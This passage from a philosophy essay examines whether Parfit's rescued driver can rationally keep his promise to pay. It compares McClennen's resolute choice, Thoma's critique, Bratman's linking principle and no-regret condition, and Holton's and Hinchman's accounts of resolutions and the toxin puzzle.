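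On this account the driver pays voluntarily and doesn't need the new aim that MacIntosh would give him. But if his preference for paying is just his decision to pay, it cannot justify that decision. McClennen saw this difficulty, and wrote in 1993 that anyone who happens to enjoy keeping to plans can violate separability. He said the case against the principle has to show that a person has a reason, not merely a taste, for taking past decisions into account. The reason he offers is that doing so helps people achieve what they already want.

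### Once the driver is home

By the time the driver has to pay, he has already received all the benefits of the plan. McClennen denies that the resolute driver's earlier self is then tyrannizing over his later one. He defends resoluteness only where both selves do better under the plan than they would without it, so that keeping to it is a kind of cooperation between them. Both in the desert and at home, the driver prefers 900 to the 870 he would have with an escrow agent, or the 0 he would have without one.

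Adrian Piper illustrates this reply in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* with Irene, who wants to diet but expects to give up. She could have her dentist wire her jaw shut. When she plans, sticking to the diet is worth 5 to her, the wired jaw 4 and giving up 1. When she is hungry, giving up is worth 5, sticking to the diet 3 and the wired jaw 1. Irene therefore does better at both times by sticking to the diet than by having her jaw wired. Piper adds that gratitude and relief at avoiding the wiring may help her persist.

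But by the time Irene is hungry, the dentist is no longer the alternative. She is choosing between 3 and 5, just as the driver at home is choosing between 900 and 1,000. The comparison with 870 or 0 shows that he has not sacrificed himself to his earlier self, but not why he should forgo the extra 100. McClennen can answer that no plan ending in 1,000 was ever open to him, and that considering only what is open now assumes separability. This is a fair answer to someone who relies on separability to prove the payment irrational, but it is less helpful to a driver who cares only about his own good and wants a reason to pay. He can see that the 1,000 is available and that nothing he does now will put him back in the desert. He would have the same doubt about the test Gauthier proposed in 1994.

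In *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, Johanna Thoma (2017) raises a further problem for the idea of cooperation between selves by asking how separate the selves are supposed to be. If they are like different people, the earlier one has imposed the plan on the later one, who never agreed to it. If they are one person who has changed her mind, it is unclear why she should still serve preferences she no longer has. Bratman also objected to this idea, because the earlier self is no longer there to cooperate with.

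This criticism counts against McClennen's treatment of Ulysses more than his treatment of the driver, whose preferences do not change. Thoma notes that in Gauthier's harvest story the farmers' constant preferences give a single standard for comparing ways of deliberating, and the driver's do the same. By that standard, being resolute in the desert is better than being sophisticated. But the standard also creates a problem for McClennen, because once the driver is home, it ranks keeping the money above paying.

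Ulysses may also have a reason to keep to his plan that the driver lacks. In *Rational Self-Commitment* (2007), Bruno Verbeek turns him into an office worker who passes a bar called the Sirens on his way home to dinner. He decides in advance to walk past, because he doesn't trust the judgment he will make when his friends call him in. Verbeek thinks this distrust makes the decision rational and gives it some authority later. The driver has no such grounds for distrusting himself, because he will be right when he judges at home that keeping the money would leave him better off.

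### Whether doing better proves a choice rational

McClennen's case depends on the claim that resolute people do better. In *Justifying Rational Choice*, Verbeek (2007) denies that success can prove that a way of choosing is rational, or that failure can prove that it is irrational. Most people accept this when luck is involved, since a sensible bet may lose and a foolish one may win. Verbeek thinks it also holds for choices over time in which the agent knows every outcome.

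One of McClennen's examples is the toxin puzzle. Only a resolute person collects the million, because the billionaire knows that a sophisticated person won't plan to drink and that a myopic one won't keep to the plan. But the resolute person does better here partly because the billionaire rewards that way of choosing, and not only because of the plans it selects. The philosopher David Velleman argued more generally that we have to discover the correct way of choosing rather than pick one for its benefits. In his view, judging ways of choosing by their success already assumes an answer about which one is correct.

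Verbeek is not sure that this would trouble a pragmatist, who never agreed that there was a truth to discover. He instead compares choice with belief. A rational belief can be false, because good methods of inquiry aim at truth but sometimes miss it. Likewise, he argues, a rational way of choosing aims at success but can fail. Gauthier had rejected such comparisons, arguing that a person can recognize that an irrational belief would make his life go better. Verbeek replies that the proper question is whether the belief would give that person more true beliefs, since truth is to belief what success is to action.

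This blocks a direct inference from "resolute people do better" to "resoluteness is rational", but it defends separability less well. Without an escrow agent, a driver who chooses separably is stranded every time he meets a stranger who can read him. He knows this in advance, so his failure is not bad luck. Verbeek himself accepts that a theory of rational planning requires a justified belief in its success, which gives McClennen some support.

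Verbeek also argues that we can't tell how a person should choose from her rankings alone, without knowing why she has them. Someone who expects to become addicted should be sophisticated and never try the drug, because she will lack the willpower to stop. An eleven-year-old boy who finds girls disgusting, but expects to change his mind, should be myopic and let the change happen, instead of enrolling in an all-male military school to prevent it.

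Resoluteness suits a woman who chooses to minimize her greatest possible regret. Depending on which of three events occurs, option A pays her 5, 2 or 10 dollars, B pays 10, 5 or 1, and C pays 0, 10 or 4. Her regret is the difference between what she gets and the most she could have got in that event. It is at most 8 with A, 9 with B and 10 with C, so she plans on A. If she first passes up B and then compares only A with C, her greatest possible regret becomes 8 with A and 6 with C, so C looks better. But she cares about what she could have had, which includes B, so she should still choose A.

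The preferences shift in all of these cases, so we cannot infer from the cases how the driver should choose. McClennen could also accept some of the cases, since he claims an advantage for resoluteness only where the earlier and later selves agree that its outcome is better than the alternative.

### Frieda's lotteries

In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), Thoma argues that taking the best means to one's ends does not require separability. Separability here means evaluating what happens in one possible state of an uncertain world independently of what happens in the others, whereas McClennen's principle concerns the stages of a plan. But Thoma's argument depends on a choice about precommitment much like the sophisticated driver's.

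Her example is Frieda, who prefers a 10 per cent chance of 5 million dollars to an 11 per cent chance of 1 million, but is cautious when she can be certain of a large prize. Suppose someone draws one of a hundred tickets, 89 of which pay nothing. If one of the other eleven comes up, Frieda may take 1 million for certain or gamble on a ten-in-eleven chance of 5 million. Before the draw she wants to gamble, but she knows that, given the choice, she will take the certain million. As a sophisticated chooser, she therefore pays a small fee to bind herself to the gamble. Whichever ticket comes up, she is poorer by that fee than if she had simply planned to gamble and done so.

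Defenders of separability say this loss shows that Frieda's preferences are irrational. Thoma replies that the argument depends on what counts as one of Frieda's ends. If she cares about the prospects themselves, and not only about the money they may bring, then at each point she does what best serves her ends and cannot be called irrational. If she cares only about the money, paying the fee is a real mistake, but she can avoid it without acquiring separable preferences, by being resolute and gambling when the time comes. Gambling goes against her preference for the certain million, but a preference between two prospects is then only a view about how to pursue money, and rationality permits more than one such view.

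The driver cannot use this permission, because at home he chooses between a certain 1,000 and a certain 900 rather than between lotteries, and he prefers the 1,000 as an outcome. Thoma points out that a person facing temptation under certainty can avoid the cost of precommitment only by acting against her preferences among outcomes, which seems irrational in itself. The driver's preferences are more stable than a tempted person's, but when he pays, he too chooses the outcome he likes less.

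## Bratman: when a plan gives a reason to follow through

Bratman agreed with McClennen that an earlier plan can change what it is rational to do later. His theory in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) explains why people need plans that they don't constantly reconsider. But it also limits how far a plan should bind the person who made it, and the driver's plan to pay seems to fall outside that limit.

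### What intentions do

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives two reasons for not leaving every decision to the last moment. Deliberation takes time and attention, which may be scarce when the moment comes. People also need to coordinate their activities with other people and with their own other plans.

Bratman's example is his own intention to fly home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. Having settled that, he has to decide how to get to the airport. His plans also have to fit together. He has arranged to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he can rule out the afternoon limousine without considering its price and compare only a cab and a bus. His intention also lets his wife plan to meet his flight.

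This would not work if he kept asking himself whether to fly home at all. An intention therefore has to resist reconsideration, sometimes even when new information comes in. Suppose a woman has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds that the theatre tickets cost more than she expected. Comparing the two again might lead her to choose the concert, but it would take time and might upset her other arrangements. If she would lose more by reconsidering than she would gain by switching, she does better to go to the play.

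People rarely decide case by case whether to reconsider a decision. They rely on habits, and Bratman judges the habits first. Such a habit is reasonable if it can be expected to serve a person's rational desires well enough in the long run. If a reasonable habit leads her not to reconsider a reasonable decision, it is reasonable for her to act on that decision, even if she would have changed her mind had she reconsidered.

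### Where the habit stops

This resembles Gauthier's early step from a useful disposition to a rational act, and it faces a similar objection. Bratman takes the objection from J. J. C. Smart, who criticized utilitarians for judging rules by their consequences and acts only by the rules. Suppose a rule of keeping promises has good consequences, but breaking a promise made to a dying person on a desert island would do more good than keeping it. Someone who accepts the rule only for its consequences has trouble explaining why she should follow it there. Smart called following a rule in such a case "superstitious rule-worship".

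Bratman answers by restricting the inference. A useful habit makes it reasonable to leave a decision alone only when it is not obvious that thinking again would be worth the trouble. When it is obvious, the person must reconsider, unless she has a special reason to distrust her judgment.

McClennen thought Bratman's theory should have led him to accept resolute choice. Bratman counts easier coordination among the benefits of stable intentions. If you know a friend doesn't lightly abandon lunch plans, you will be readier to make plans with her. McClennen argued that someone facing the toxin offer has to coordinate in the same way with his own later self, so a useful policy of not reconsidering should cover that case too. Bratman accepted the point about coordination but rejected the conclusion, because by the afternoon it is obvious that drinking will bring only sickness, and the habit of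 not reconsidering no longer decides whether he should drink.

The same reasoning seems to apply to the driver, though this is an inference from Bratman's theory. A driver who expects to need other people's help has reason to be reliable, as the friend in the lunch example does. But Parfit's driver has nothing more to gain from the stranger, and he can see at once that 1,000 is more than 900. Unlike Verbeek's office worker outside the bar, he has no reason to distrust that judgment.

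Bratman suggests that the restriction may not apply to someone designing an artificial planning agent. The designer can build in whatever strategy of reconsideration works best overall, without also having to justify each act to herself. By that reasoning, she might sensibly build a driver that always pays. A human driver who wants to justify both his habit and his act is in a harder position.

### The linking principle and later regret

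In the theatre example, the woman learns something new. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (1999) considers people who foresee everything relevant and still expect to prefer something else when the time comes. He keeps what he calls the linking principle, roughly that one can rationally form an intention only if one expects carrying it out to be rational. The dispute is over what makes carrying out an intention rational.

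Joseph Alberts reconstructs the argument in *Bratman on Intending*. On what Bratman calls the standard view, which act is rational depends on how the agent ranks the options at the time of action. Sophisticated choosers accept both this view and the linking principle, while resolute choosers accept only the linking principle.

Bratman tests both approaches on Ann, who likes to read after dinner but can't concentrate if she has had more than one beer. Before dinner she prefers one beer and her book. After the first beer she prefers a second, but later in the evening she goes back to her original preference. If Ann is sophisticated, she cannot rationally plan to stop at one beer, since she knows she will rank the second one higher when the time comes. Bratman thinks she can rationally make this plan and keep to it.

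Resolute choice gives the answer Bratman wants for Ann, but it also requires you to drink the toxin. He objects that agents are "temporally and causally located", which resolute choice ignores. By the time you have to drink, the million is either in your account or not, and you control only whether you get sick. Lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) are blunter, comparing the resolute agent to a machine locked into its plan.

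Bratman's alternative is the no-regret condition. When the time comes to act, a person should consider how she will feel at "plan's end", when she looks back on what she did. If she would be glad to have followed through and would regret having given up, then, other things being equal, she should follow through, even though she now prefers not to.

Ann meets both parts of the condition. Later in the evening she will be glad if she stopped at one beer and sorry if she didn't. The toxin drinker meets neither, because he would regret making himself sick for nothing and wouldn't regret not drinking. He can foresee this when the billionaire makes the offer, so by the linking principle he cannot rationally form the intention to drink, and he doesn't get the million.

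The condition requires that people can predict their regrets. John Schwenkler (2024), in *How Temptation Works*, objects that a tempted person is often confident that giving in will make her very happy, and is sometimes right. This is a bigger problem for Ann at the table than for the driver, whose preferences do not change.

### The driver looks back

Applying the no-regret condition to the driver is again an inference from the theory. If he pays, then a week later he is glad to be home, but he knows that the payment did not get him there and that he has 900 when he could have had 1,000. If he keeps the money, he has 1,000 and nothing to regret. The condition therefore gives him no reason to pay. Since he can foresee this in the desert, the linking principle implies that he cannot rationally intend to pay, so the stranger drives on.

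A driver who would later be ashamed of cheating his rescuer might well satisfy the no-regret condition. But his shame would show that he cared about the stranger or his promise, and Parfit's driver cares about neither.

Gauthier also accepts a version of the linking principle, which MacIntosh lists among the principles of *Assure and Threaten*, but he and Bratman draw opposite conclusions from it. Gauthier starts with the way of deliberating that makes the driver's whole life go better. That way favours paying, so paying is rational and the driver can intend to do it. Bratman considers only what the driver still controls when he gets home. By then he can affect whether he gives up 100 but not whether he was rescued, so paying is not rational and he cannot rationally intend it.

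Bratman's answer fits the choice the driver faces at home, but a rational planner who reasons this way will be stranded in the desert whenever the stranger can tell what he will do. Gauthier would say that such deliberation defeats its own aim. Parfit could accept both this result and the linking principle, since the driver might still make himself trustworthy by some means other than deliberation.

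### Reasons to intend and reasons to act

Gauthier's and McClennen's arguments depend on the benefits of an intention bearing on whether the later act is rational. An example in Alfred Mele's *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* (1992) illustrates the difficulty. Ted is convinced that an evil genius will trick him into drinking any non-lethal toxin nearby, unless he is going to drink it intentionally. When the billionaire makes his offer, Ted reasons that he will drink the toxin anyway, so he might as well intend to and collect the million.

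Ted thinks he has no reason to drink the toxin, but unlike most people, he does not expect to leave it alone. Mele uses him to illustrate a possible constraint on intending, that nobody can intend to do something while believing that he won't, or probably won't, do it. Most people can't win the million partly because they know they will have no reason to drink, and so expect not to. Parfit's driver faces much the same constraint when he tries to decide to pay.

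Mele recognizes that even Ted's success can be doubted. On a common view, people act intentionally only when they act for a reason, so if Ted has no reason to drink, it is unclear how he could drink intentionally, or expect to. But if he can form the intention, his case counts against inferring a good reason to act directly from a good reason to intend.

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier does not rely on that inference alone, because he defends a whole way of deliberating. McClennen defends a way of carrying out plans. Both still have to explain how the earlier benefit becomes a reason for the later act. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* identifies them as the most prominent dissenters from the widely held view that ordinary rational agents cannot form the intention to drink the toxin just by deciding to.

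### Objections to the no-regret condition

Alberts argues that Bratman's position conflicts with the requirement that intentions be consistent with beliefs. As he reads Bratman, a rational person should form the intention to drink the toxin, collect the million and then not drink it. But someone who foresees this knows that she won't drink the toxin, so she has not formed an intention to drink it.

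The objection would be decisive against that position, but it probably isn't Bratman's. Edward Hinchman, in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention* (2014), takes the no-regret condition to explain why you cannot form the intention in the first place. This reading fits the linking principle much better and avoids the inconsistency, but it means you don't get the million or, in the driver's case, the ride.

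Hinchman's own objection is about which kind of regret matters. Someone who drank the toxin might not be disappointed with the outcome, since he would be a millionaire after one bad day, but he would feel like an idiot for drinking it when he already had the money. Hinchman thinks this second attitude is the important one, because it is directed at the person's trust in his own earlier intention.

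He also denies that plan's end can simply be the point after which a person's attitude no longer changes. Suppose you are about to join a cult that will make you hate your parents for good. You decide to spend a week with them first to show them how much you love them. You expect to regret that week for the rest of your life, but this doesn't stop you from intending it, because you don't think the regret will be fair.

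Hinchman therefore replaces Bratman's test with one based on narrative. When you form an intention, you tell a kind of story in which your acting self is a character and an even later self is the audience. You need to expect the story to keep making sense to a listener who can appreciate it, even if you never become that listener. Hinchman's earlier paper *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) similarly bases commitment on a form of self-trust.

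This revision helps the driver only if he can make sense of the payment. Most people can make sense of a story in which a stranger rescues a man who then pays what he promised. But if the driver cares only about his own good, his story ends with him giving away 100 when paying can no longer benefit him. He would not be disappointed to have 900, but he might still feel foolish for paying.

### Not reopening the question

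Richard Holton explains how people keep their resolutions without making later regret the test. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, he describes a resolution as an intention meant to stand firm against desires one expects to have. On his account, people show weakness of will when they unreasonably revise a resolution because of those desires. Some revisions are reasonable. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, would be merely stubborn to persist through an enormous thirst.

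Holton denies that keeping a resolution is just a matter of one desire outweighing another. It usually takes effort, which he attributes to a separate capacity for will-power. On his account, the driver would only have to keep his resolution without reconsidering it, rather than change his aims as MacIntosh proposed.

Schwenkler describes Holton's example of Homer, who has resolved to run every morning. If Homer reconsidered in his warm bed, he would decide to stay there. Instead he gets up and runs because he resolved to. Holton thinks Homer can be rational in running because he doesn't reconsider. The driver might likewise walk into his house, fetch the 100 and hand it over without asking whether he should.

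Whether the driver could rationally plan on this depends on how one states the linking principle. In *Strength of Will*, Holton (2009) distinguishes two versions. According to the strong version, an agent shouldn't form an intention if they believe that they should revise it if they reconsidered it when the time came. This rules out the driver's intention, since he knows that he would choose the 1,000 if he reconsidered. According to the weak version, an agent shouldn't form an intention if they believe that they should in fact reconsider and revise it. This allows the driver's intention, provided that he may rationally avoid reconsidering it.

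Bratman's restriction on habits may close that gap. If it will be obvious to the driver that he would do better to keep the money, he ought to reconsider, and the weak version also rules out his intention to pay. Unlike Homer, who has reason to distrust the judgment he would make in bed, the driver has no reason to distrust his own.

Hinchman reports that Holton doesn't think anyone could form the intention to drink in an isolated toxin case, but thinks people could if such cases were common. If a perverse god gave the necessities of life only to those who intended to undergo some pointless suffering afterwards, it would be rational to cultivate a disposition not to reconsider such intentions, and to teach it to one's children.

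The driver's case could be made to recur in the same way. If he expected to be stranded ten times and found each time by a different stranger who could read him, a disposition to pay without reconsidering would be worth 9,000 to him over the ten nights. Without it, he would get nothing. Once he had the disposition, he could expect to pay, so he would satisfy Mele's constraint on belief. On the first nine rides, he would also have an ordinary reason to protect the disposition, since he would need it again. On the tenth, he would pay only because he did not reconsider.

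Hinchman objects that making toxin cases common doesn't remove the problem. You can still see beforehand that you will feel like an idiot for drinking, when you could have reconsidered without losing anything and kept the money. The driver on his tenth ride can say the same about paying the 100. Holton's account explains how the driver could pay even though what he wants hasn't changed, and perhaps without being irrational, but it gives him no argument for paying once he has asked himself whether he should.

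Schwenkler thinks that both Holton and Bratman overlook people who break a decision without reopening it. For example, a pianist who has decided not to drink enough to affect his playing may tell himself that a few sips don't count. A driver who promised exactly 100 could not easily do this, but Parfit's driver promises only "a great reward", and once he is home he might persuade himself that 20 is great enough.

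### Governing oneself over time

Bratman later came to think that the usefulness of planning could not fully explain why a person should keep to a plan in a particular case. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) adds an appeal to self-governance. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, says the no-regret condition gained a new basis in a broader account of what makes an action fully one's own.

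Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, holds that people govern themselves at a given moment when their practical standpoint, roughly where they stand on what matters, guides what they do. Governing oneself over time also requires that the earlier intention refers to the later one, that the later one follows through on the earlier, and that the detailed plans fit together. Bratman compares this to people acting together, though he does not think a person is literally several agents.

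He illustrates the difference with Jean-Paul Sartre's young man, who must choose between staying with his mother and fighting for the Free French. The young man cannot rank these options. If he decides to stay and then switches, he may govern himself at each moment, but his choices are no longer connected over time. His earlier decision therefore gives him some reason to stay, even though he could reasonably have chosen to fight at the start.

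Temptation is harder, because a person who sticks to her resolution to have one drink at a party acts against what she judges best at the time. Bratman proposes that one of her ends may be to govern her own life over time. If this end matters enough to her, her standpoint at the party can come to favour keeping the resolution, though other ends may still outweigh it.

Bratman appeals to later regret to explain why such an end does not also favour drinking the toxin, even though drinking it would carry out an earlier decision. A plan extends to the point at which one looks back on it, and someone who will regret drinking the toxin is not acting together with her later self. Bratman doesn't think he can just give the sickness more weight, because he could not explain why self-governance should sometimes outweigh wine but never a day's illness.

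If the driver would regret paying, this account gives him no more reason to pay than the earlier one did. Unlike Sartre's young man, he has no difficulty ranking his options, since he prefers 1,000 to 900. But a driver who valued governing his own life over time might not regret paying, just as Ann does not regret stopping at one beer. Bratman argues that planning agents are under some rational pressure to have this end, so Parfit's driver may be at fault if he lacks it. Even so, a driver who cares only about getting home and keeping his money will regret paying the 100, so the end does not support his paying.
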